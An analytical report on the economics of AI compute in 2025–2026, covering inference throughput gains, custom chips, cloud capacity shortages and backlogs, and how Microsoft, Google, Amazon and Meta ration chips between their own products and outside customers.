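Better software can have an effect of the same size. On its earnings call of 29 April 2026, Microsoft reported a 40% gain in inference throughput for the models most used by its assistant Copilot. By the end of July, it reported a fourfold gain for Copilot workloads since January. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call, reports a further rise of more than 50% in the third quarter. If Microsoft measured the same thing each time, Copilot's throughput rose about sixfold in nine months. By comparison, the company expected to double its physical capacity in two years.

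The sixfold figure probably overstates the improvement for any one model on any one chip. Microsoft credits both software and hardware, and has not disclosed the mix of requests or how fast users got their answers. It was also moving work to its own smaller models at the same time, and reported that one of them cut the GPU cost of images in PowerPoint by up to 84%. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that 90% of Copilot queries now go through an automatic mode, which picks a model for each task by quality, speed and cost. Whether the saving came from better software or a smaller model makes no difference to a customer who gets an equally good answer, but only a saving from better software would help a company that rents the chips to run its own model.

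Gains this large are possible because a chip generating text leaves most of its arithmetic capacity unused while it waits for data from memory, and because engineers have several ways to shorten that wait or avoid some of the work altogether.

The simplest is to store numbers in fewer bits. If the example's model kept its parameters and context in 4 bits instead of 8, each step would fetch half as much data and the model would generate text twice as fast, though the answers would still have to be good enough. Reusing stored context also helps. Without it, DeepSeek would have had to process 2.3 times as many input tokens that day.

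Many providers also read prompts and write answers on separate chips, so that a long prompt doesn't delay everyone else's answers. It is hard to choose how many chips to give each task, because the best split depends on the lengths of the prompts and answers. On a server with eight H100s, Pandey and colleagues found that one chip should read and seven should write when prompts had about 1,000 tokens and answers 2,000. With prompts of 33,000 tokens and answers of about 250, the best split was six reading and two writing. A provider that keeps one ratio can therefore lose much of its output when customers start pasting in long documents. Pandey and colleagues calculate that the loss would be 41–43% of throughput on the workload that suited the ratio least.

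The design of the model matters even more. Most large models are now mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters into blocks called experts and use only a few experts for each token. The Qwen3 models that Pandey and colleagues tested use 8 experts out of 128, so that part of the model needs a sixteenth of the arithmetic it would need if every expert were used. Memory traffic falls much less when many conversations are served together, because different conversations need different experts. Erdil estimates the share of experts that a chip must fetch as 1 − (1 − 1/*s*)ᵇ, where *s* is the number of experts divided by the number in use and *b* is again the number of conversations. With *s* at 16, a single conversation needs 6% of the experts at each step, and 64 conversations need 98%. A provider needs very large batches, with the experts spread over many chips, to benefit fully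 from such a model.

Large providers can get more service from each chip. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) finds that each server produces more as more servers join to run one model, because each holds fewer of the model's experts and uses them for more users. Within the range where this holds, doubling the number of chips slightly more than doubles the service. A company with ten servers can't match this output per server by running them longer, because the gain requires both more servers and enough requests to keep them busy.

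New models also run slowly at first. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement in 26 days for DeepSeek's V4 model after its release. Much of that gain must have come from fixing untuned first-day software, so operators of mature services should not expect anything similar. But it shows how little a chip may deliver until engineers have adapted the software to a particular model.

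Faster installation brings a smaller gain. Microsoft said in April that it had cut the time between a GPU's delivery and its first use by nearly 20% in its biggest regions since the start of the year, and in July that it had cut the time by nearly 50% over the whole financial year. If a fleet grows 2.5-fold a year and installation takes three months, only about 80% of the chips delivered would be running. Cutting the installation time by 20% would raise the number of running chips by about 5%, and halving it would raise the number by 12%. These are one-time gains, but they come when the chips are newest and worth the most.

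### Custom chips and power

Microsoft brought the first of its Maia 200 chips online in January 2026. On that month's earnings call, it said that Maia's total cost, including running costs, was over 30% better than that of the newest hardware in its fleet. In April it put the advantage at over 30% more tokens per dollar, or about 23% less per token. By July the chip was running models from OpenAI and Microsoft.

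Microsoft doesn't say which chip it compared Maia with, or at what speed per user. Independent measurements of the chips that cloud companies design are also scarce. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which accompany a public benchmark of inference hardware, still list results for Google's TPUv7 as coming soon. A saving of this size is plausible, since a company that designs its own chip avoids most of Nvidia's profit margin. It is modest compared with the software gains, though the two multiply. A company can spread the cost of designing a chip only if it has enough work to fill a great many of them.

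For a company that has run out of power, tokens per watt matter more than tokens per dollar. Microsoft reports that Maia 200 performs 40% better per watt with the company's own models, which it designs together with the chip. In a data center that already uses all its available electricity, that gain could provide up to 40% more service, while a cheaper chip with the same performance per watt would add none.

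Based on OpenAI's figures, each H100-equivalent uses 1.1 kilowatts, so a gigawatt can run about 900,000 of them. The request in the worked example takes 1.4 chip-seconds, or about 0.44 watt-hours. If every chip handled only such requests, a gigawatt could serve about 630,000 per second.

Microsoft added about a gigawatt of capacity in each of the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026, counting ordinary computing as well as AI. In April, its finance chief, Amy Hood, still expected capacity to be short at least through the end of the year. She said in July that processors have fairly short lead times compared with land and buildings, so Microsoft can order them later. A company that buys chips before its data centers are ready can't switch them on. Renting capacity shifts this risk but doesn't remove it. According to AlphaSense, suppliers are late delivering some of the GPU capacity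 Microsoft is renting, and Microsoft now expects it in the first half of 2027.

An operator with more chips than it can power could run each chip at lower power and use the electricity saved to run more of them. Nvidia lets operators lower the H100's power limit from its maximum of 700 watts. Chips that are generating text spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, so running their cores more slowly would probably reduce their speed only a little. Processing prompts would slow down more.

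### What a chip count predicts

Counts in H100-equivalents give a fair idea of how much input text a company's chips could process. They also indicate how much capacity a company gains by buying more of the same chips. With the same model, the same software and enough demand, twice as many chips serve about twice as many users.

They do much worse at comparing different chips, even the H100 and the H200, which count as equal. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* measured 74 tokens per second per chip, input and output combined, when each user received 50 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* measured 982 for the same task. The cost per million tokens falls from $4.38 to $0.34. The likely reason is memory. At 8 bits each, the model's 671 billion parameters do not fit on eight H100s but leave plenty of room for stored context on eight H200s. This is close to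 a worst case for the H100, and a smaller model would narrow the gap. When SemiAnalysis dropped the speed requirement, the H100 reached 1,376 tokens per second and the H200 reached 2,965, about twice as many.

The H100's output varied 18-fold depending on how the provider ran it, mainly on how fast the answers had to appear. Two companies with equal stocks of chips could serve very different numbers of people if one sold quick replies to programmers and the other processed documents overnight.

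A bigger fleet also does little to speed up a single answer. Spreading a model over more chips shortens the time it takes to fetch the parameters, but the chips then spend longer exchanging results. Erdil calculates that Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, reaches its top speed of about 234 tokens per second on 26 H100s, and that more chips would make it slower. Many companies much smaller than the hyperscalers can obtain 26 chips. Beyond that point, faster answers require different hardware or a different model. There is therefore much better reason to expect a larger fleet to support more users and longer tasks than to give faster answers.

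A large lead in chips is better evidence than a small one that a company can serve more requests. Google owned about five times as many H100-equivalents as Oracle at the end of 2025. Microsoft reported a bigger improvement than that for Copilot in nine months, so software could in principle have closed the gap, but only if Google's own software had not improved. Much of the software for running models is open source, and the large companies all employ people to tune it, so improvements tend to raise everyone's output together. A fivefold lead in chips therefore probably means a company could serve more requests, but a lead of 30%, such as Microsoft may have had over Meta, could disappear after a quarter of successful engineering work or with a different split between training and inference.

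## What happens to customers when the chips run short?

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, has already sold most of its computing capacity for 2027. Chief executive Andy Jassy said on a podcast in October 2026 that AWS had "largely sold out all the big chunks" for that year, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*. Capacity for 2026 was sold out, and so was a good part of 2028's. Amazon keeps some capacity for customers who rent by the hour and for Bedrock, its service for running AI models for customers.

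Microsoft and Oracle describe a similar shortage. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in late October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Oracle's demand for AI training and inference is growing faster than supply, according to 智通财经's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)AI豪赌迎来回报！Q1业绩超预期、云基础设施业务营收猛增121% RPO冲上6640亿美元* (2026). The head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian, spoke of "extraordinary demand" for TPUs, which does not necessarily mean a shortage (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). But in June, *Explosive AI Demand Pushes Hyperscaler Backlog to $2.1 Trillion* (Evans, 2026) counted Google among four cloud companies that all expected to be short of capacity for some time.

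| Company | Cloud revenue, latest quarter | Growth in a year | Backlog | Backlog a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% | $578 billion | $200 billion |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | about $530 billion | $155 billion |
| Microsoft (revenue: Azure only) | $33.2 billion | 48% | $677 billion | about $390 billion |
| Oracle (revenue: cloud infrastructure only) | $7.4 billion | 121% | $664 billion | $455 billion |

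Backlog is contracted revenue for products and services the company has not yet delivered. The Google Cloud figure is converted from the 3.7 trillion, apparently in yuan, given by 王 (2026) in *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿*. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is about $530 billion, which is consistent with a November headline by Evans that put the four companies' combined backlog at nearly $2.5 trillion. Microsoft's figure comes from its *FY27 Q1* and covers all its business customers, including those who only subscribe to Office. Google Cloud's 103% revenue growth includes TPU systems that it sells outright, so its rental business grew by less than that.

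The shortage has not slowed sales. AWS grew 20% in the third quarter of 2025 and 37% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), before reaching 39% in the third. Google Cloud's growth rose from 82% to 103% in one quarter. When customers take everything a company installs, its revenue grows about as fast as its capacity. Amazon expects to double its power capacity between 2025 and the end of 2027, according to Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. That is growth of 41% a year, and Jassy forecasts that AWS revenue will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. The match is suggestive but not exact, since the periods differ and revenue per watt can change.

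Much of the backlog depends on data centers that don't exist yet. Oracle, for example, brought in $11.6 billion from all its cloud services in the quarter. At that rate, it would need 14 years to deliver what it has sold, compared with about three years for AWS.

### Long commitments and places in the queue

Cloud prices have risen, but they can't move freely enough to bring demand down to match supply. Sellers have already committed most of their chips under long contracts and can raise the price only on the rest, so they also decide who gets chips in other ways.

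When chips run short, cloud companies mostly favor customers who commit for years. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy said in July that AWS's AI customers usually sign for at least five years. By his account, servers and networking equipment pay for themselves in under three years, so a five-year contract covers the cost of the hardware and leaves Amazon about two years of profit, even if demand falls. This shifts the risk of falling demand to the customer. Anthropic, for example, has promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, nearly $7 billion a year, and must pay even if it does not use the chips.

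A startup with a year's cash can't make that kind of commitment, and neither can a hospital that doesn't yet know how much AI it will use in 2029. Rationing chips by commitment therefore favors large companies and those with generous investors, even when a smaller customer would pay more per hour.

Some customers also pay in advance or supply their own chips. Oracle signed more than $30 billion of these AI contracts between June and August 2026, and they required no extra capital from Oracle, according to the Chinese news site that publishes 鲍. Customers who supply chips use Oracle's buildings and staff to run them. Google is installing TPU systems on the premises of customers who have a data center but lack chips. Customers who can provide money, chips or a data center get served sooner.

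Even customers who sign may have to wait. Oracle expects no revenue from those contracts before its 2028 financial year, which begins in June 2027. At AWS, a company that wants a very large block of chips at the end of 2026 mostly has to choose from dates in 2028. Amazon is already discussing deals of hundreds of megawatts or more for 2029 (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*).

Cloud companies also have to wait for capacity they rent. Late GPU deliveries helped keep Microsoft's capital spending below forecasts in the third quarter. Azure still beat analysts' forecasts by nearly $1 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*), so at most the delays slowed Microsoft's growth.

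### What has happened to prices

Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. It thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, mainly because programmers were using its models as agents. In April, Anthropic signed large new contracts with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier.

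Prices seem to have stayed high through the summer. On its September call, Oracle said it had renewed or resold every GPU whose contract expired between June and August, at 20% above the original price. Most of those GPUs were at least four years old. Oracle also reported that 97.9% of its GPUs were in use.

A 20% increase on a four-year-old chip is much more remarkable than it sounds. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have typically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. After four years, a dollar spent on new chips should therefore buy 1.3⁴, or about 2.9, times as much computing as it did at the start, and an old chip should rent for only about 35% of its original price. Oracle got 120%, roughly three and a half times as much. (This assumes that the original contracts were about as old as the chips. If Oracle had already renewed them once at a lower price, the gap is smaller.)

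Customers will probably also pay more for capacity they book now. Amazon told investors in July that new long-term contracts would reflect the rising cost of components, especially memory, which had added $20 billion to its planned spending for the year. This part of the increase would remain even if there were enough chips for everyone. Customers who signed five-year contracts in 2024 or 2025 are protected from it for now, which gives them an advantage over competitors who waited.

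### Limits on smaller customers

A company without a long contract has to rely on whatever capacity the seller has held back. Developers have had trouble getting on-demand machines from AWS and other providers, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). These reports come from an online discussion of Jassy's remarks, where people who had been turned away had more reason to post than others, so they don't show how common the problem is.

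Surprisingly, though, the machines in question were ordinary servers without AI chips. One likely reason is that AI agents use ordinary processors for much of the work when they test programs or search databases. Amazon says this demand is driving sales of its own processor, Graviton. Scarce memory also affects servers of every kind. As other companies use more AI, a company that uses none may therefore find it harder to rent a server.

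Cloud companies also give each account a quota, which limits how many machines it can run or how many tokens it can use per minute, and customers have to apply for more. Quotas existed long before the AI boom, partly to stop a stolen account from running up a large bill. During a shortage, they also let the seller spread the remaining chips over many customers. A customer who is refused an increase is in effect waiting in line without being able to see its place.

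Buying tokens is often easier than renting machines. Amazon's Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, which it could not have done if Amazon had sold all its chips in large blocks. Amazon has reason to reserve capacity for Bedrock, because the service can batch requests from many customers on chips that one small customer would leave mostly idle. The shortage therefore gives small customers a reason to stop running their own models and buy from a catalogue that a cloud company controls.

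AI developers also ration access for their own users. OpenAI did so openly in March 2025, when a new image generator in ChatGPT became popular within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "our GPUs are melting" and announced temporary rate limits, which cap how much each person can use the service in a given period. He later warned that capacity problems would delay new releases and sometimes slow the service.

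Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers in August 2025. It said that a few people were running its coding agent around the clock and that others were sharing or reselling accounts, and it expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Those reasons concern fairness and cost as well as a shortage of chips, so Anthropic's limits are weaker evidence of a chip shortage than OpenAI's. Agents strain flat-rate subscriptions because a subscriber who pays a fixed monthly price has no financial reason to stop an agent that can work all night.

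Slower service is a milder form of rationing. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge half price for batch jobs, which may take up to 24 hours. The discount helps them shift work that isn't urgent to hours when the chips would otherwise be less busy.

Outright refusal is the hardest form of shortage to observe, because a company that never got an account does not appear in anyone's results. It is occasionally reported, as in October 2025, when Bloomberg wrote that Microsoft was restricting new Azure subscriptions in some regions, including Northern Virginia and Texas. In July 2026, Jassy told investors that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet all of that year's demand, which meant that some customers would get less than they asked for, or nothing. A cloud company with its own AI products also has to decide whether to limit capacity for those products or for its customers first.

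### How OpenAI outgrew Microsoft

OpenAI is the clearest case of a customer that went elsewhere for chips. In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft supplied the supercomputers OpenAI could not afford to build, and in return OpenAI had to run everything on Azure. They kept this arrangement when Microsoft invested far more in January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT launched.

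The first exception came in June 2024, when OpenAI began to use Oracle's data centers. The companies presented Oracle's capacity as an extension of Azure, so the exclusivity formally remained intact. They said they made the arrangement because OpenAI needed to keep growing.

Microsoft gave up exclusivity on new capacity on 21 January 2025, the day OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to build its own network of data centers with Oracle and other partners. From then on, Microsoft had a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI could buy new capacity from others only if Microsoft declined to supply it. OpenAI signed with Google later that year. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, in an agreement in which OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Within a week, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon, and Altman said that advanced AI needed "massive, reliable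 compute". Epoch AI dates a further deal with Amazon to February 2026.

OpenAI could now run its models on other companies' chips, but businesses that wanted to use those models through a big cloud platform still had to go to Azure. This remaining exclusivity ended in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's models appeared on Bedrock one day later, according to a GeekWire headline linked from Bishop (2026), *Amazon earnings preview*.

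A shortage of chips explains the earlier steps better than the last one. OpenAI's data-center capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, and its internal forecast for 2027 was in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, OpenAI has to add about 1.3 gigawatts a quarter for two years. Microsoft has recently been adding about one gigawatt a quarter for all its customers and products, so OpenAI would have needed other suppliers even if Microsoft had given it all the new capacity.

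The spring 2026 change had more to do with where customers already kept their data and software. Many companies keep theirs on AWS and prefer to run AI models nearby. As long as OpenAI sold only through Azure, those companies had a reason to choose Claude, which was already on Bedrock, and more chips at Microsoft would not have removed that reason.

Microsoft lost part of OpenAI's growth, but it is hard to say how much. OpenAI's contract with Oracle alone is worth around $300 billion, and Microsoft might have had some of that revenue if it had built capacity faster. Still, Microsoft kept OpenAI as a very large customer, its own backlog grew by 73% in the following year, and it could not have served both OpenAI and everyone else.

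Anthropic spreads its work over several suppliers too. Because every large supplier is short of chips, a customer who is unhappy with one can't easily move everything to another, and usually adds a second or third supplier instead. A shortage therefore probably reduces a cloud company's market share more than its existing revenue. Google Cloud added about $15.5 billion of quarterly revenue in a year, AWS $13 billion and Azure $10.8 billion. These figures only partly support the idea that chip supply determines growth. Google owns the most chips and added the most revenue, but some of its gain came from selling TPU systems outright, and Azure added less than AWS even though Microsoft probably owned more AI chips than Amazon at the end of 2025.

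### Could the sellers be exaggerating?

Cloud companies have good reasons to say they are sold out. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than it took in over the 12 months to September, and its shares fell 7% after it reported this, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). An executive who says customers have already bought the capacity is telling investors that the money is safe. The claim also encourages undecided customers to sign long contracts before others do.

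Still, there is evidence for the 2026 shortage besides executives' statements. Rental prices rose, which would not have happened if many chips had been idle. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and would have little reason to do so if it had spare chips. Oracle's 97.9% utilization is self-reported and counts a rented chip as used even if the customer does little with it, but Oracle also raised the price of four-year-old GPUs, and it could hardly have done that if newer ones had been plentiful.

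The backlog is much weaker evidence, especially about demand in 2028 and beyond, partly because a few customers account for a very large part of it. A single OpenAI contract makes up nearly half of Oracle's $664 billion backlog, according to CBINEWS's *Oracle云基础设施业务激增121%，驱动业绩超预期* (2026). That contract, OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft, its first contract with Amazon and the $567 billion that Anthropic may spend on compute total more than $1.1 trillion, just under half of the four companies' combined backlog. This is only a rough guide to the two customers' share, because some of Anthropic's money will go to SpaceX and others outside the four, OpenAI has already used part of its commitment to Microsoft, and the total leaves out OpenAI's later deal with Amazon.

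By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic used only about 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. The two companies therefore make up a far larger share of the demand sellers expect than of the demand they were serving then. Demand from other customers is growing too. Oracle's backlog excluding OpenAI more than doubled in a year.

Some demand may also appear in two companies' backlogs. Suppose a developer signs a $10 billion contract with Microsoft, and Microsoft rents half of the capacity from a neocloud for $4 billion. The two sellers report a combined backlog of $14 billion, although the developer will spend only $10 billion. For the four companies in the table, this double counting is limited to deals with one another, such as Oracle's plan to offer Google's TPUs.

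OpenAI and Anthropic are both reserving chips for the customers they hope to have in 2028, and many of those are the same customers, so their forecasts can overlap. If a bank moves its programmers from one developer's model to the other's, it needs only one set of chips, but both developers may have booked a set for it.

In other industries, buyers who fear a shortage sometimes order from several suppliers and cancel what they don't need, which makes demand look larger than it is. Contracts like Anthropic's with Microsoft make this expensive, because the customer pays whether or not it uses the chips. Over-ordering is still possible, because a customer that promises to pay $300 billion may not be able to. OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on customers who can leave at short notice and who have cheaper open-weight models to choose from.

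If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would be the most exposed, because Oracle already has $125 billion of debt. Customers still waiting for chips could benefit, since Oracle would have to find new tenants for very large data centers and might have to cut prices. The shortage, which now seems certain to last into 2028, could then end much sooner.

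## Who gets the chips when a cloud company also sells its own AI products?

During a shortage, every AI chip that Microsoft uses to run its assistant Copilot is one it can't rent to a customer of Azure, its cloud business. Microsoft's opportunity cost is the full market rent for that chip. If Microsoft had chips to spare, the cost would be close to zero, because the chip would otherwise sit idle.

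Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, a year in which its capacity grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million. If its capacity averaged one million H100 equivalents, it paid about $16,000 in rent for each that year, or $4,000 a quarter.

A product has to earn more than its chips would earn in rent to justify using them. If each subscriber to an AI assistant brings in $300 a year, one H100e has to serve 54 subscribers to match its rental income, and the subscriptions also have to pay for software, salespeople and perhaps another company's model. A chat assistant can easily serve that many, since OpenAI had only about one H100e for inference for every 1,150 users, but an agent that works all day may need too much computing power per subscriber to do so.

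Chips used for research earn nothing while the project runs, but the result may save chips later. Suppose a company uses 50,000 chips for three months to train a model that lets it run its assistant on 20,000 fewer chips. It gives up 150,000 chip-months of rent and then gets back 20,000 a month, so it breaks even after using the new model for seven and a half months. Microsoft reported such a saving in July 2026, when it said that one of its own voice models had cut GPU costs by 89% in Dynamics 365, its software for sales and customer service.

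### Copilot first, Azure last

Microsoft has been unusually open about how it makes this choice. On its October 2025 earnings call, finance chief Amy Hood said Azure bore most of the shortage because Copilot, security products and the programming platform GitHub had priority, according to StatementDog's Chinese-language summary, *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. She couldn't say exactly how much revenue this had cost.

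On Microsoft's call of 28 January 2026, an analyst remarked that capital expenditure was growing faster than investors had expected and Azure perhaps a little more slowly. Hood replied that new GPUs go first to Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, the company's assistants for office workers and programmers, then to research and product development, and that Azure customers get the remainder. She suggested that investors read the Azure forecast as an "allocated capacity guide". The forecast depends on how much capacity Microsoft gives Azure, and would be higher if it were based on demand alone.

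Customers who are served last bear most of the effect of unexpected changes in supply or demand. Suppose a cloud company's fleet grows from 100 chips to 120 in a year while its own needs grow from 40 to 55. The supply left for outside customers grows from 60 chips to 65, an increase of only 8%, even though the fleet grew by 20%. If the company's own needs had stayed at 40, outside customers would have had 80.

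Hood also said on the January call that customers had already contracted for many of the new GPUs for most of their useful life. This suggests that Azure gets more than leftovers, since Microsoft can't promise a chip to OpenAI for years and then give it to Copilot. The order of priority probably applies to chips that Microsoft hasn't yet promised to anyone. Customers without large contracts come last, behind both Copilot and OpenAI.

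### What "over 40" was worth

Azure grew 39% in the December 2025 quarter. Hood said the figure "would have been over 40" if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in that quarter and the one before.

Nobody outside Microsoft could convert this lost growth into dollars at the time, because the company first published Azure's quarterly revenue in September 2026, according to The Star's *Microsoft reveals Azure cloud sales in reporting shift* (2026). Restated figures in eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* (2026) put Azure's revenue at $72.6 billion in the year to June 2025. The last quarter brought in $20.7 billion, so the other three averaged $17.3 billion. The December 2024 quarter was the middle of those three, so its revenue was probably close to that average, and one percentage point of growth a year later was worth about $173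 million. Microsoft therefore gave up roughly $170 million or more in Azure revenue in the December 2025 quarter, when Azure's total was about $24 billion.

A percentage point of Azure's growth is now worth more in dollars. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Azure's revenue rose 48% to $33.2 billion in the September 2026 quarter. Revenue in the same quarter a year earlier was therefore about $22.4 billion, so each point of growth was worth about $224 million.

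The calculation isn't exact, partly because Microsoft changed what it counts as Azure. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure* (2026), Azure no longer includes GitHub, Security Copilot and some other products. This makes little difference to growth, which for the June 2026 quarter was 43% under the old definition (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft*) and 42% under the new one. Exchange rates matter more. Without their effect, Azure grew 38% in the December 2025 quarter. If Hood was comparing with that number, the gap was at least two points, or about $350 million.

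This gives only a lower bound. "Over 40" could mean 41 or 48. Hood's comparison covers only GPUs that came online in the second half of 2025, but Copilot and Microsoft's researchers were already using older ones. A GPU that came online in mid-December could also have earned only two weeks' rent by the end of the quarter, so it would have earned more in the next.

The true figure probably wasn't far above 40%, though. Hood was answering a complaint about Azure's growth and had good reason to give the highest number she could defend. If the answer had been 50%, she probably wouldn't have said "over 40". Growth of 41–44% would mean that Microsoft gave up two to five points of growth, or about $350 million to $870 million in revenue. At $4,000 a quarter for each H100e, that is the rent on roughly 90,000 to 220,000 H100e. Chip makers sold about 8 million H100e in the second half of 2025, and if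 Microsoft got its usual 15–18%, it received 1.2 to 1.4 million. It would then have kept between 6% and 18% of its new chips for its own use, or more if many of them came online late in the quarter. This is a guess that depends on several other guesses, but it suggests that Azure customers still got most of the new chips even though Microsoft put them last.

Forgone rent is also different from lost profit, because the GPUs that Microsoft kept were running products that people pay for. Keeping them may have cost Azure several hundred million dollars and still made Microsoft better off. Microsoft doesn't publish how much Copilot earns per chip.

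### Why Microsoft puts its own products first

Chief executive Satya Nadella told the same analyst, "we don't want to maximize just one business of ours". He wants to divide scarce capacity to win the customers who will bring in the most profit over time, and considers a new Copilot or GitHub subscriber as important as a new Azure customer.

This is a reasonable argument, but outsiders can't check it without knowing Copilot's margins. A simpler reason to serve subscribers first is that they may cancel if Copilot becomes slow. Companies still waiting for their first GPUs on Azure haven't paid anything yet, and they may well keep waiting because every other large cloud is short of chips too.

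Nadella also wants to depend less on a handful of very large buyers. On the October 2026 call, he said that four customers who buy a lot of capacity and produce a few quarters of growth are "not a business as far as I'm concerned" (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Microsoft may still sell to them if the price is right, but otherwise it will wait and build a broader group of customers.

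Techzine's *Microsoft will start disclosing Azure revenue* reports that analysts at Stifel, an investment bank, estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of Azure's revenue growth in the year to June 2026. Azure's revenue grew by $29.3 billion that year, so OpenAI's share of the growth would be nearly $15 billion. Microsoft says that customers other than frontier developers provided nearly 90% of its $214 billion in cloud revenue, which includes Office subscriptions. If the other 10% or so was all spent on Azure, frontier developers made up about a fifth of Azure's revenue. Their share of Azure's AI chips must be much higher, because many of Azure's other customers mainly rent ordinary servers and databases.

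### From July to October 2026

Microsoft apparently still followed this order in the summer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, relays a Business Insider report from late July in which Microsoft executives said computing power was so scarce that Copilot got it before Azure customers. Microsoft had also raised its cloud salespeople's quotas by 30%, even though Azure customers had lower priority for chips. The report is second-hand, but it agrees with what Hood had said publicly.

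Copilot was growing quickly enough to need much of the new capacity. Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot rose from 15 million in January to over 30 million in July. Conversations per user nearly doubled in a year, or rose about 40% in six months if growth was steady. Together, these increases imply about 2.8 times as many conversations in July as in January. The throughput of Copilot workloads rose fourfold over the same period, so the same chips could have handled all the additional conversations with 30% of their capacity to spare. In practice they probably had less to spare, because Copilot had also begun doing longer, multi-step tasks.

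By October, efficiency gains across the GPU fleet had let Microsoft give more capacity to outside customers using Foundry, Hood said. Foundry is the part of Azure where businesses build agents and pay for models by the token, and its revenue more than tripled in a year. In January, Microsoft had already credited efficiency gains with freeing some capacity for Azure, but the effect seems to have been much larger this time. Azure's revenue beat analysts' forecasts by nearly $1 billion, or more than four percentage points of growth.

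GPU savings explain only part of that surprise. Microsoft also found unused capacity among its ordinary processors and earned more per token than it had expected. Foundry's growth probably doesn't mean that Microsoft has reversed its priorities, because Copilot can still come first and leave more chips for everyone else if it needs fewer for each conversation. Nadella now describes the whole fleet as "one pool" that Microsoft divides according to demand. Higher token prices give Microsoft a stronger reason to give outside customers more of that pool.

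The gains are also hard to predict. Hood forecast Azure growth of 49–50% in the last quarter of 2026, partly on the assumption that engineers would find further savings to offset late deliveries of rented GPUs. She told analysts that some of the engineers' ideas work and others don't. An Azure customer's chance of getting more capacity this winter therefore depends partly on how well Microsoft's engineers can tune Copilot.

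Foundry customers get tokens rather than GPUs, so a startup that wants to rent a few thousand GPUs to train its own model gains little when Microsoft gives Foundry more chips. Some of those tokens also come from Microsoft's own models, so a chip assigned to customers may still be running a Microsoft product.

### How Google, Amazon and Meta divide their chips

Google's split of its chips is ambiguous in the same way. The half of its machine learning compute that goes to Google Cloud also runs Gemini, Google's own model, for businesses. When an insurance company sends a request to Gemini through Google Cloud, the TPU that processes it counts towards Cloud's half, although no outside developer can rent that TPU at that moment.

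Google had about 4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, so Cloud's half was about 2 million. If Gemini used half a million of those (a figure invented for illustration), 1.5 million were left to rent out, or 30% of the 5 million that Google owned. Epoch AI guesses only that Gemini uses less compute inside Cloud than older applications, such as recommending videos, use in the rest of the company. It therefore puts Google DeepMind's total, including the Gemini requests that Cloud handles, at slightly under half of the fleet.

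Amazon appears to sell a larger share of its capacity to outsiders, but much of that goes to Anthropic. Anthropic uses Amazon's largest Trainium site, in Indiana, which had about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a fifth of all the AI compute Amazon owned. Anthropic also rents more from Amazon elsewhere. Amazon reserves some capacity for Bedrock and hourly customers, which protects small buyers in a way that Microsoft's order does not, but it hasn't disclosed how much. Amazon also runs its own models and its assistant Alexa, and Epoch AI says it knows little about how much compute Amazon or Microsoft uses to develop frontier models.

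At Meta, the main competition for chips is internal, between frontier AI and the systems that select posts and advertisements. Those systems used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025 and bring in most of its revenue. They are also large AI models, built on the same basic design as chatbots. Later in 2025, Zuckerberg promised Meta's new research division "industry-leading levels of compute", and Epoch AI thinks the balance has probably shifted towards frontier AI. Meta can make this shift without taking chips away from advertising, because it also rents chips from other companies.

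Meta also knows the opportunity cost of its chips better than most companies, because outsiders have offered to rent them for well above what it paid. When it refuses, it is betting that its own models will eventually be worth more than the rent.

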